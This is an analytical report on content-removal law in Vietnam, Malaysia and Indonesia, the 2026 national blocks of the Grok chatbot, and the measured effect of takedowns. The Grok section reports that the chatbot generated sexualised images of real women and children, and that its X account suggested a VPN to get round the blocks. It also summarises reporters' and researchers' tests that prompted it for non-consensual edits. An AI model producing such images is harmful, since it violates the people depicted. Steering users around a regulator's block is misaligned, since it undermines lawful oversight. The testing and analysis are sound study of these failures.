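Companies must also look for prohibited content without waiting for a demand. The 24 hours run from when the company receives a demand. If the police send one about the bank clip at 10 pm, the platform has until 10 pm the next day, ten hours after the bank was supposed to close. If they treat the clip as a national security emergency, the deadline is 4 am. Kian Vesteinsson of the US non-profit Freedom House told Alam that such short limits push platforms to "over-remove content". The decree refers to restricting or deleting content "in Vietnam", so geoblocking seems to be enough to comply, which limits the effect on readers abroad.

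A second channel runs through the Department of Broadcasting, Television and Electronic Information, which became part of the culture ministry after the government dissolved the information ministry in 2025. The public can report content to the Vietnam Anti-Fake News Centre (VAFC). According to Anh Quân (2026), in *Facebook, TikTok tăng cường xử lý vi phạm nội dung*, the centre received 1,287 reports in roughly the first half of 2026, including 850 about "toxic" information, 145 about fake news and 58 about financial fraud.

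"Toxic" (*xấu độc*) is thus by far the largest category, and also the vaguest. Decree 333 requires access providers to connect to a system for blocking toxic and illegal information, but its definitions do not explain the term. VAFC said it had resolved every report or passed it to the competent authority, but the figures do not show how many it rejected as unjustified.

### Decree 147 and the end of the anonymous account

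Decree 147, issued on 9 November 2024 and in force from 25 December, made these duties routine for foreign platforms. It covers any foreign platform that leases data storage in Vietnam or receives at least 100,000 visits a month from the country, averaged over six months. These platforms have 60 days to give the authorities their contact details, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam introduces additional requirements relating to provision of information and internet services*. The threshold is low enough that a small foreign forum popular with Vietnamese students could be covered, whereas Malaysia requires a licence only from platforms with at least eight million users.

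Once covered, the platform must monitor its service and remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a written or electronic demand. The information ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and other authorised bodies could issue these demands, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam requires Facebook, Google to remove illegal content in 24 hours* (2024).

Platforms also had until late March 2025 to verify their active users by Vietnamese mobile number or, for people without one, by personal identification number. Anyone who sells goods by livestream must use the identification number, according to VGP's *Social media platforms have to authenticate users via phone numbers* (2024), an article on the government's news portal. Unverified accounts can no longer post, comment, livestream or share.

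This means that a poster risks being identified as well as having the content removed. Vietnamese police can ask the platform who posted the bank clip, and it must answer within 24 hours, or within three hours if the police consider national security or someone's life to be in danger. Internet providers must also be able to link an IP address to a subscriber's name, identification number and home address. These rules help to catch fraudsters who haven't used a stolen identity or a foreign account, but they work at least as well against ordinary users who mock an official.

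Decree 333 repeats the verification rules and makes suspension easier. The thresholds for Decree 147 come from the compliance firm ASL Gate.

| | Decree 147 (2024) | Decree 333 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | 24 hours | 24 hours; 6 in a national security emergency |
| First threshold for repeat offenders | Five violations in 30 days | Three violations in 30 days, for up to 60 days' suspension |
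| Second threshold | Ten violations in 90 days | Ten violations in 90 days, for up to 180 days' suspension |

Under Decree 333, a platform can limit the account's visibility in Vietnam instead of suspending it. The measure becomes indefinite if the account has posted content that infringes national security, if violations continue after three suspensions, or if the authorities consider the account a tool for further violations. A single post can therefore lead to a permanent ban if the police classify it as a security matter.

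A student who posts four AI-made parodies of officials in one month can lose her account for two months if the police object to three of them. She would also lose access to her contacts, her unrelated posts and any business she runs from the account. No court has to find any of the parodies unlawful. A limit on posting new videos would stop the parodies with less damage, but the decree does not list that measure.

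It is unclear how the two decrees fit together. Decree 147 defines unlawful content by reference to Article 8 of the 2018 law, according to the Vietnamese legal database Thu Vien Phap Luat (2024), but that law is no longer in force. In July 2026 the government was also drafting a ban on under-16s posting, commenting and reacting. A draft decree in September would require the owners of accounts, pages and groups with at least a million followers or members to give the state their contact details (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam's draft decree would require major social media accounts to provide contact*, 2026).

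### What the 94% compliance rate measures

In June 2026 the department's deputy director, Nguyễn Thị Thanh Huyền, announced that foreign platforms had complied with more than 94% of demands to block or remove content in the first half of the year. The rate covers Facebook, TikTok and YouTube together, according to VnReview's *Việt Nam yêu cầu gỡ nội dung vi phạm* (2026). Anh Quân gives the counts for each company.

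| Company | Individual items | Accounts, pages, groups or channels | Related content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2,147 | 63 | Includes 17 items on Threads, the first removals there at Vietnam's request |
| TikTok | 275 | 440 | 10 audio files linked to about 115,000 videos |
| YouTube | 545 | 18 | Nearly 13,000 videos on the blocked channels, with 165 million views |

The rate is the share of the government's demands that platforms satisfied. It does not measure how much harmful content exists, how much of it the authorities find, or whether the demands were justified. As in Malaysia, the government has not broken the demands down by legal ground, so they could have concerned mostly scams or mostly criticism. It also has not published the demands that platforms refused, which would best show what the platforms think goes too far.

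The rate may also partly reflect a target. *Vietnam's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, describes removing over 90% of flagged content as a requirement of Decree 147. A platform that knows this has a reason to stay above 90% even when it objects to individual demands.

The item counts understate how much users lost. The department counts an audio file on TikTok as one removal, but taking down a sound normally mutes the videos that use it. Ten files affected about 115,000 videos, some of which may have been dance clips or family films. The 18 YouTube channels had nearly 13,000 videos between them, and the department is unlikely to have reviewed each one.

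Comparisons over time are difficult too. In 2024 Facebook, Google and TikTok removed 15,995 items, according to VOV's *Vietnam pushes cross-border platforms to remove nearly 16,000 violations in 2024*. The individual items for the first half of 2026 add up to only 2,967, even though Meta's count was about one and a half times that of a year earlier and YouTube's had more than doubled. Either removals fell sharply in early 2025 or the department changed its method of counting.

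The platforms' clearest change is that they respond faster. TikTok used to respond in 24 to 48 hours and now takes three to 12, well inside the legal limit. The faster response would help against a bank panic, but it leaves less time to examine each demand.

It is unclear whether the figures include demands from the cybersecurity police, who have their own channel. Like Indonesia's totals, the figures do not list AI-generated content separately.

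### Telegram and the threat of a block

Platforms comply partly because the government can cut them off from about 85 million internet users. In May 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology, which regulates telecoms, ordered telecoms companies to block the messaging service Telegram and report back by 2 June. Reuters reported that the order relied on police figures showing that 68% of the 9,600 Telegram channels and groups in Vietnam broke the law, through fraud, drug trafficking and other offences. The authorities complained that Telegram had not cooperated in fighting crime. Telegram said it had answered legal requests on time and had just received a notice about a registration procedure, with a deadline of 27 May.

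The government had a serious reason to act, since it had few other options against large-scale fraud on a service that ignored the police. But by the police's own figures, about 3,000 of the channels and groups had done nothing wrong. The order affected them and everyone who used Telegram for private messages, so it was a poor fit for the stated harm. Like Indonesia's blocks in 2022, it also shows other companies that they could be blocked.

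Decree 333 adds an intermediate step. If a foreign company fails to act on three written requests within a period of up to six months, the Minister of Public Security can order it to store user data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there. The company then has 12 months to comply. Meta is the only one of the five largest US technology companies without a local office, according to Alam. Vesteinsson called the data requirement "fundamentally a surveillance concern", because the police can more easily get data from a server inside the country.

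A demand can cover an entire app or service, not just a post, so in principle the police could use the 24-hour procedure against an AI video generator available in Vietnam.

### Fines and prison for people who post

People who post falsehoods can be fined as well as have their posts removed. Since 1 July 2026, Decree 174 has set fines of 20 to 30 million dong (about US$800 to US$1,200) for sharing false or defamatory information that harms an organisation's reputation or a person's honour. For falsehoods that cause public panic, disrupt the economy or hinder officials, the fine is 30 to 50 million dong, according to Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026). The higher range also applies to content that distorts history or denies revolutionary achievements. Under the previous rules, from 2020, the fine for an individual who shared false information was five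 to ten million dong.

The man with the bank clip would probably face a fine in the higher range, but so might someone who believed the clip and shared it, because the fines apply to sharing as well as posting. The range depends on the harm that officials attribute to the post, not on the use of AI in itself.

A case from June 2026 shows how slight that harm can be. During a record heatwave in Hanoi, photos spread online that seemed to show rice grains bursting into popcorn as they dried in the sun. The Ministry of Public Security announced on Facebook that it had fined the person behind them 7.5 million dong (US$285) for spreading false information, according to Alam. It is unclear whether the photos were AI-generated, but that would probably not have affected the fine, which was for the falsehood. The same photos could now bring a fine of at least 20 million dong if officials decided they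 had harmed someone's reputation.

Popcorn in a rice field is the kind of exaggeration people make in every heatwave, and it is hard to identify anyone it harmed. A false report of a flood or dam failure, however, could send rescuers to the wrong place. Vietnam's rules set different fines for the two, but both are offences. A clear exemption for jokes that no reasonable person would believe would protect the popcorn claim but not the false flood warning.

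Other people have paid fines for sharing a ghost story and for a meme about a biofuel that the government had made compulsory. The authorities publish many of these penalties on Facebook, along with the person's initials, area and a photo with the face obscured. Lana Z. of ARTICLE 19 told Alam that fining ordinary users takes fewer resources than prosecuting them and still discourages others. It is unclear how many of the published fines concerned AI-generated content.

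Decree 330, issued on 19 August 2026, sets administrative penalties for breaches of the cybersecurity law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026). It also lets officials of communes, the lowest tier of government, impose fines of up to 100 million dong (about US$3,825) for certain violations, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Vietnam's Decree 330 Powers Online Crackdown* (2026). A commune official may well know the person who posted a complaint about the commune, or be the subject of it, and so meets the test of independence less well than a distant ministry.

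Fines apply only to conduct that is not a crime, and two articles of the Penal Code make it hard to predict what counts as one. Article 117 punishes making, storing or spreading material for the purpose of opposing the state. The penalty is five to 12 years in prison, or 10 to 20 in especially serious cases, and preparing to commit the offence carries one to five years. The article covers both material that defames the government and fabricated material that causes public alarm. An AI-made video of a minister announcing a bank closure could fall under it if prosecutors argued that its maker intended to oppose the state.

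Article 331 does not require such a purpose. It punishes "abusing democratic freedoms", including freedom of speech, to infringe the interests of the state or the lawful rights of others. The maximum sentence is three years, or seven if the act harms security or public order. Neither article applies only to false statements, so an accurate post can lead to prosecution. The authorities have often used both against government critics. Someone who makes a satirical deepfake of a leader therefore cannot easily tell whether he risks removal of the video, a fine of 30 million dong or prison.

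### Complaints and courts

Vietnamese law offers a general route for challenging officials. Under the Law on Complaints, a person can ask the body that made an administrative decision to reconsider it, and then either complain to the next higher authority or sue. The Law on Administrative Procedure also allows a lawsuit without a prior complaint. A police demand to delete a post looks like an administrative decision that affects the poster, although neither law was written for takedown orders.

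Despite that principle, a poster faces several obstacles to getting a hearing. He has to know that there was a demand, but Decree 333 does not require the police to tell him, and the platform may cite only its own guidelines, as in Malaysia. In July 2026, users who called for a boycott of the conglomerate Vingroup over forest clearance complained that Threads had removed their posts for breaching its terms of service. They could not tell from the notice whether an official had been involved, and there is no public evidence that one was.

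Administrative courts also cannot hear cases about decisions that are state secrets in defence, security or foreign affairs. Decree 333 allows the police to withhold information about removal measures on grounds of state secrecy or operational need, so the police could keep the most political demands away from a judge by classifying them. Even a court that heard a case would not be fully independent, since the Communist Party leads both the courts and the state's cybersecurity work.

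The decree itself provides two remedies. Anyone who suffers damage because an official abused a cybersecurity measure is entitled to compensation, but would have to prove abuse, not just a mistake. The authorities can also restore an account they have blocked indefinitely if the grounds no longer apply, they made an error, new facts emerge or they find that nobody used it for violations. The article on restoring accounts does not specify who may apply or how soon the authorities must answer. It lists no grounds for restoring a deleted post or an account suspended for 180 days.

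It is unclear whether anyone has challenged a removal demand through the complaint procedure or the courts. A platform would be better placed to try than a user, because it has the written demand and can afford lawyers, but it would be suing the ministry that can order its service shut down.

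## Blocking a whole AI service: Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Blocking the tool is meant to stop people from making new images, rather than only removing existing ones, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for something else.

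### From the first notice to the blocks

Grok has its own app and website. Since December 2024 it has also been part of X, Musk's social media platform, where users can tag it in a public thread and get an answer there. In December 2025 xAI rolled out image editing. A stranger could now reply to a woman's holiday photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks, some of them depicting minors (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*).

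*Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026) also cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts to manipulate photos with Grok in ten minutes on 2 January. It adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that looks for child abuse images, found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 apparently made with the tool.

MCMC, the Malaysian regulator, sent notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. X replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on its system for user reports. MCMC found that this did not address the risks in the tool's design and operation, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026).

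By 9 January xAI had limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Payment details may make an abuser easier to identify, but the limit did not stop subscribers from using Grok to undress people in images.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed on Sunday. Alexander Sabar, the Indonesian ministry official who oversees the digital space, said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

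Indonesia relied on Article 9 of Regulation 5/2020, under which an online service must not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. "Facilitate" describes an image generator fairly well. Malaysia's legal basis is less clear. MCMC said Grok's images might break section 233, which makes it an offence to send certain harmful messages, but that offence does not in itself give MCMC the power to block a service. The Online Safety Act, which had been in force for only ten days, lets MCMC instruct network companies to restrict part of a service, but Bernama's account of MCMC's statement does not mention that Act.

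On 13 January MCMC announced that it would sue X and xAI for failing to keep Malaysian users safe. It argued that the companies could be liable even though users had generated the images, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). It also accused them of taking "no remedial action", which was an overstatement, since xAI had at least restricted the feature to subscribers. It is unclear whether MCMC filed the lawsuit.

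### Why deleting images one by one was not enough

Takedown orders apply only to content that already exists. Fontana and colleagues write that making and spreading a fake nude used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private and distributing it elsewhere. On X, a single public reply does all of this. An order to remove the reply comes after other people have seen the image, and the user can then ask for another with a different pose. Software that recognises copies of a deleted image is of little use because each picture is new.

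Malaysia's usual procedure, which gives a platform 17 hours to hide an AI-made nude after a woman reports it, is poorly suited to Grok. At the peak in early January, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Even at 1,000 images an hour worldwide, Grok would have produced 17,000 more in the time allowed for hiding one. The woman also has to find out that the image exists before she can report it.

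Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said it deleted such content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the authorities. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues later collected, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the sexualised images, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending these repeat users early would have prevented many images. But the other 669 users had one case each, and suspending them after the image was public would have been too late to protect the person in it.

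xAI runs the system that processes each Grok request and can make it refuse, whereas the maker of photo-editing software cannot see what customers do with it. In his argument, Musk treats the two products alike. The Indonesian legal site Literasi Hukum notes that the debate over platforms' liability for users' content becomes sharper when the platform also supplies the tool used to make that content.

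Musk also objected that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT could put people in bikinis. When the newspaper Kompas tried this, ChatGPT warned about the request while Gemini responded to it. Reuters used more prompts and found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused requests that Grok had often fulfilled. The comparison supports the regulators more than Musk because it shows that effective safeguards were feasible.

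### How far the blocks reached

Internet providers blocked Grok's app and website in Malaysia, but TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) found a day later that Grok still worked inside X. This is most likely because the chatbot inside X uses X's own connection, which providers cannot cut without blocking X. Indonesia had about 25 million X accounts in early 2025, so blocking Grok completely there would have silenced far more people than it protected.

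The blocks therefore covered the standalone app but not the public threads where strangers were editing women's photos, which was where the abuse was most visible. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, could still reach the app. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's account on X posted an apology for the inconvenience and suggested using a VPN.

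In Indonesia, Kompas could still use Grok through its website and X at 7 am on 12 January, two days after the announcement, although only subscribers could edit images. Meutya Hafid, the digital minister, had not specified which Grok services the block covered or how long it would last. Some X users reported that their direct messages had stopped working. It is unclear whether the block caused this, but if so, it disrupted private conversations while the chatbot remained available.

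The gaps made the blocks both less useful and less damaging, because people determined to make abusive images could still do so and others could still use Grok to check news stories. The blocks' main effect was probably to put pressure on X, since only X and xAI could switch off image editing and leave the rest of the chatbot running.

### What X changed, and how the blocks ended

On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to paying subscribers, according to DW. X said it would also geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, by both the Grok account and Grok in X, wherever such images were illegal, but it did not specify which countries. The announcement came within days of the two blocks, but it also followed pressure from Britain, India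 and the European Union, so it cannot be attributed to the blocks alone.

MCMC restored access to Grok in Malaysia on 23 January, two days after meeting with the communications ministry and X. X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Vibes reported that MCMC called these "initial confirmations" and promised to keep monitoring.

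Indonesia took longer to restore access. On 26 January Meutya told parliament that Grok would stay blocked until the government was certain of its compliance, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). X Corp then sent her a letter promising stronger technical protection, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. On 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access conditionally. ANTARA reported that Sabar called the letter a basis for evaluation, "not the end of supervision", and threatened a new block if X broke its promises.

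Malaysia had demanded "effective safeguards" and Indonesia had demanded certainty of compliance, yet both governments restored access largely on X's assurances. Indonesia's ministry said it would verify and keep testing the measures, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Neither government appears to have published test results that would let outsiders judge whether X had met the conditions.

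### What independent tests found

According to The Washington Times (2026), free users could still edit images on 15 January, despite the new rule limiting this to subscribers.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran a larger test. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had lifted its block. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters report as carried by the Irish Examiner, added that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images, so the improvement was mainly in public posts. The reporters did not request full nudity, and none of them was in Malaysia or Indonesia, where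 X may have applied stricter limits.

Between 19 February and 27 March, after both blocks had ended, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations, of which 50,041 contained a generated image that they could analyse. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and a person checked each flagged case. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations, or about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. In more than half of those, Grok had changed the person's clothes to a sexualised outfit, which X had said in January that the Grok account would no longer allow.

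This is strong evidence that the safeguards did not fully work, but weaker evidence of how much they helped. The researchers had no comparable rate for early January and did not report results by country. They also could not check consent, although the user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 conversations.

Complaints continued through the year. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation into the deepfakes that remained. In November, two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies for designing and launching the chatbot without adequate safeguards, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia appears to have carried out its threat to act again.

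### Were the blocks overreach?

The first argument for the blocks is the harm the images cause. Sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults violate the rights of the people shown, which makes them among the clearest grounds for restricting expression. Meutya called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Any company could have foreseen that a tool producing them would get it into trouble.

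It was harder to foresee what the companies had to do about it, because neither government published a standard for "effective" safeguards, such as a maximum failure rate on test prompts. Section 233 is also poorly suited to action against a chatbot's maker, because prosecutors must prove a harmful purpose, as the Federal Court confirmed two weeks after Malaysia restored access. They could prove this more easily for the user who typed the request than for xAI.

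Malaysia gave X fair warning, with two notices over eight days and a chance to reply to each. It is less clear how Indonesia warned X. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that the ministry had published critical findings about Grok before the block, and RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* describes the ministry's request for an explanation at the time of the block as a repeated one. Neither report gives a deadline that X missed.

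Both decisions were weak on independence, although no minister was protecting his own reputation. In each country, the same office found the violation, chose the measure and decided when it would end, and no court approved the block. MCMC had used the courts before. In 2025 it sued Telegram and two of its channels, and it won a default judgment against the channels that November, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC presses ahead with legal action against X over user safety* (2026).

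X could probably have appealed to a tribunal in Malaysia, but in Indonesia it would have had to appeal to the minister who had blocked Grok. Negotiating was quicker in both countries. Ordinary users had no part in those talks and lost access to the app for all purposes.

Blocking all of Grok was a broad response compared with the abuse. Fontana and colleagues found that about one public conversation in 1,300 produced a sexualised image of a real person. The rate was probably much higher in early January, and private use of the app may differ. Even so, most people who lost access had done nothing wrong. The governments could have first ordered X to disable editing photos of people within a few days, and blocked the service only if X refused. Malaysia came close to this in its notices, but it demanded safeguards without naming the feature.

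Some civil society groups supported blocking Grok. Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism, which campaigns for free expression, called the block "timely" in Malaysiakini's *Action against Grok* and argued that the country should do more. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who heads the Indonesian anti-hoax organisation Mafindo, wanted the government to also block 19 "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos. Musk, by contrast, described moves to block Grok or X as attempts to censor free speech, and xAI answered the Associated Press with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies."

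Musk's objection is weak for fake nudes but would be stronger if a government blocked a tool over political content. In 2024 the monitoring company NewsGuard tested image generators on 20 false narratives. Grok produced false images for 80% of them, Midjourney for 45% and OpenAI's DALL-E for 10%. Under a rule against "facilitating" prohibited content, a ministry could use similar figures to block a generator that makes fake images of politicians, including parodies. President Prabowo has been the subject of deepfakes. The argument for blocking Grok depended on an unusually clear harm, a company that had received warnings and competitors whose safeguards worked. A government that wanted to block a tool for producing "disinformation" would struggle to show such a clear harm.

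A time limit would make blocks on whole services safer without preventing quick action. A block could, for example, lapse after 14 days unless a court confirmed it. Malaysia's 12-day block would have ended within that limit, while Indonesia's ministry would have needed a judge's approval by 24 January. Courts can rule on such tools. In March, one in Amsterdam barred Grok from producing sexualised images in the Netherlands, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). That was about two months after the two blocks, so waiting for a full ruling before blocking Grok would have left it running at the height of the abuse.

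## What removal achieves and what it removes by mistake

Governments usually report takedowns as the number of items that platforms removed. This number measures compliance, but not how many people the removals kept from seeing the items (exposure) or whether fewer people were fooled (belief). If a platform deletes the fake bank announcement after every depositor has seen it, the platform has complied fully, but the deletion has not reduced depositors' exposure, and they may still believe that the bank is closing.

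### What the official counts measure

In November 2026 Fahmi Fadzil, Malaysia's communications minister, told Parliament that his bullying figures count items removed, not criminal cases or victims (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія видалила близько 40 000 постів про цькування з соціальних мереж*). The 40,214 removals could therefore have helped tens of thousands of people, or a few hundred who were each the target of many posts.

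Even the compliance rate is hard to work out. MCMC asked platforms to remove 47,412 cyberbullying posts between January and 27 October, according to The Star's *Over 47,000 cyberbullying posts flagged by MCMC in 2027* (2026). If these are the same kind of post as the 40,214 removed by 15 November, platforms removed at most 85% of them and left up at least 7,000. Platforms removed 95% of the deepfake fraud posts that MCMC reported in 2025. The difference may be because it is harder to agree on what counts as bullying than on what counts as a scam.

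The number of removal requests partly depends on where officials look. By 15 November MCMC had sent TikTok 103,149 removal requests about scams this year, compared with 85,203 for Facebook and 15,117 for Threads (Haizan, 2026, *TikTok Atasi Facebook, MCMC Minta Padam Lebih 103,000 Kandungan Scam*). The deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, concluded that scammers now use TikTok more than any other platform. That may be true, but MCMC would also send more requests if TikTok users reported more scams or officials searched the app more thoroughly.

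Compliance rates also depend on whether they count requests or items, because one request can list thousands of items. In the first half of 2021, Indonesia ranked tenth in the world for the number of removal requests it sent Google but first for the number of items in them, according to Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*. A platform that granted nine small requests and refused one very large one could truthfully report a high compliance rate by counting requests or a very low one by counting items.

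The Vietnamese compliance rate is better supported. The government puts it at more than 94%, and the advocacy group Legal Initiatives for Vietnam also found that platforms consistently complied with over 90% of requests, according to Global Voices' *How tech companies enable censorship in Vietnam* (2024). The government presents the rate as a success, but the group finds it alarming because a significant part of the removed content criticizes the government.

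### How much a quick removal prevents

Most posts get the bulk of their views early. Suppose that half of a post's eventual views come within *h* hours, half of the remaining views in the next *h* hours, and so on. Removal after *T* hours then prevents this share of the views:

share prevented = 2^(−T/h)

If *h* is six, removal after four hours prevents about 63% of the views, and removal after 24 hours prevents about 6%.

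Six hours is only an illustration, but Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) provide data for a realistic value in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, a study of more than two million Facebook posts by US news publishers and influencers from around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Posts received 90% of their engagement (comments, shares and reactions) within 30 hours. If views follow the same pattern, *h* is about nine hours, so removal after four hours prevents nearly three quarters of the views and removal after 24 hours prevents about 16%.

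The same study allows a rough check on the formula. In the weeks before the attack, publishers' removed posts had stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and the researchers estimated that removal prevented 21.2% of their engagement, close to the formula's 20%. The match is partly luck, because the median doesn't reflect the wide range of removal times and the researchers could only estimate when each post disappeared.

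They also found that Facebook began removing older posts on 12 January, six days after the attack. These 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' engagement, but in a government total each would count the same as a removal within minutes of posting.

The table applies the formula to the legal deadlines in the earlier sections. It assumes that the man posts the bank clip at 8 pm, that *h* is nine and that the platform uses all the time it has. Singapore is not in the table because ministers there set a deadline in each direction they issue.

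| Procedure | Clip disappears | Hours online | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia: order at 10 pm, no advance notice | 2 am | 6 | 63% |
| Vietnam: emergency demand at 10 pm | 4 am | 8 | 54% |
| Malaysia: user reports the clip as fraud at 8:30 pm | 9:30 am | 13.5 | 35% |
| Malaysia: user reports it as other harmful content at 8:30 pm | 1:30 pm | 17.5 | 26% |
| Indonesia: advance notice at 10 pm, then an order | 2 pm | 18 | 25% |
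| Vietnam: ordinary demand at 10 pm | 10 pm the next day | 26 | 14% |

The steps before the deadline matter as much as the deadline. With advance notice, Indonesia's four-hour rule prevents 25% of views instead of 63%. Every row also assumes that someone reports the clip within two hours. If the Indonesian ministry first noticed it at 8 am and ordered its removal at once, the platform could leave it up until noon, and removal would prevent only 29% of views.

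Evidence from Europe suggests that late discovery is a larger problem than slow responses to notices. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, analysed a year of platforms' submissions to a European Union database. They estimated that content the platforms classed as illegal stayed online for an average of six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. But most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after notification. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before notification, when a legal deadline has not yet started to run.

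The researchers also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took a day on average, it reduced the number of people reached by about 60%, far more than the formula's 16%. The estimates differ partly because the simulation removes posts at random times, so many disappear well before the average. Varying the removal times in the formula in the same way raises its estimate to about 35%. The remaining gap probably comes from how the simulation models sharing. Both results support removal within hours, but they differ on how much a 24-hour rule achieves, and neither method uses data on Southeast Asian users.

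Platforms can also reduce exposure without removing anything. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust Threads' algorithms to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta took specific topics off the app's trending list in Vietnam but left the posts in users' feeds and in search, according to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*. The change probably reduced the posts' audience, but a count of removed items would not include it.

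### Copies and replacement channels

The formula assumes that a removed post does not come back. Suppose a platform removes the bank clip after six hours and prevents 63% of its views, but someone reposts it at once to an audience half the size. The net reduction in views falls to 13% of the original total. Similarly, in Singapore, videos like those attacking Prime Minister Wong resurfaced after YouTube had removed most of the originals.

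Larger campaigns also seem to recover. Google closed around 3,700 China-linked YouTube channels in October 2025 and 6,280 in December, according to Odessa Journal, which interprets the rise as a sign that operators open new accounts faster than Google can close old ones. The rise could also mean that Google got better at finding the channels.

Google closed more than 4,000 Indonesia-linked YouTube channels in the last three months of 2025. Between July and September 2026 it closed more than 19,000 channels that supported the Indonesian government, more than it closed for China or Russia, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Google attributed them to coordinated influence operations, which use networks of accounts to push a political message while hiding who is behind it. Baharudin and Tehusijarana (2026) report in *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says* that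 about 99% of the Indonesia-linked closures in the past five years came after September 2025. The rise suggests that closing channels did not deter the operators, though Google may also have been searching harder.

Google closed these channels without a government order, and Komdigi objected. On 20 November, Komdigi asked Google to justify the closures thoroughly and explain how it had determined where the operators were, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia asks Google to clarify removal of 19,000 YouTube channels, ministry says* (2026). Putra's *Komdigi Minta Klarifikasi Google Usai 19 Ribu Kanal YouTube Ditutup* (2026) reports that Komdigi also complained that Google had not adequately explained which kinds of account it had closed, what they had done wrong or why it linked them to Indonesia. Google reportedly acknowledged that its findings lacked sufficient explanation, according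 to The Star's *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says* (2026).

The complaint is reasonable. A typical entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of channels, the country linked to them, the language and whom the content supported or criticised. Outsiders cannot check a finding from these details or tell how many viewers the channels had. If Google was wrong about 1% of the Indonesian channels, about 190 people lost a channel by mistake. The ministry said moderation should be transparent, accountable, proportionate and fair, and that outsiders should be able to test the evidence behind it. By that standard, it should also publish the grounds for its own removal orders.

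### What corrections and labels do to belief

Removing a falsehood protects people who have not yet seen it but does nothing for those who have. A correction can reach both groups. Singapore relies on corrections, so the best evidence of their effect should come from there, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a POFMA notice changes what readers believe.

The closest evidence is a 2023 survey with 1,004 responses, described in RSIS's *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024). More than half of respondents agreed that the law effectively prevented falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them. In each of the ten cases the researchers presented, more than 80% of respondents believed the government's clarification rather than the original post.

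RSIS concludes that the law is "fit for purpose", but the survey supports a weaker conclusion. Measuring the effect of a notice would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who saw only the post. Without that comparison, the survey cannot rule out that some of the 80% never believed the post. The first two questions asked for opinions about the law's effects, which respondents could not observe directly.

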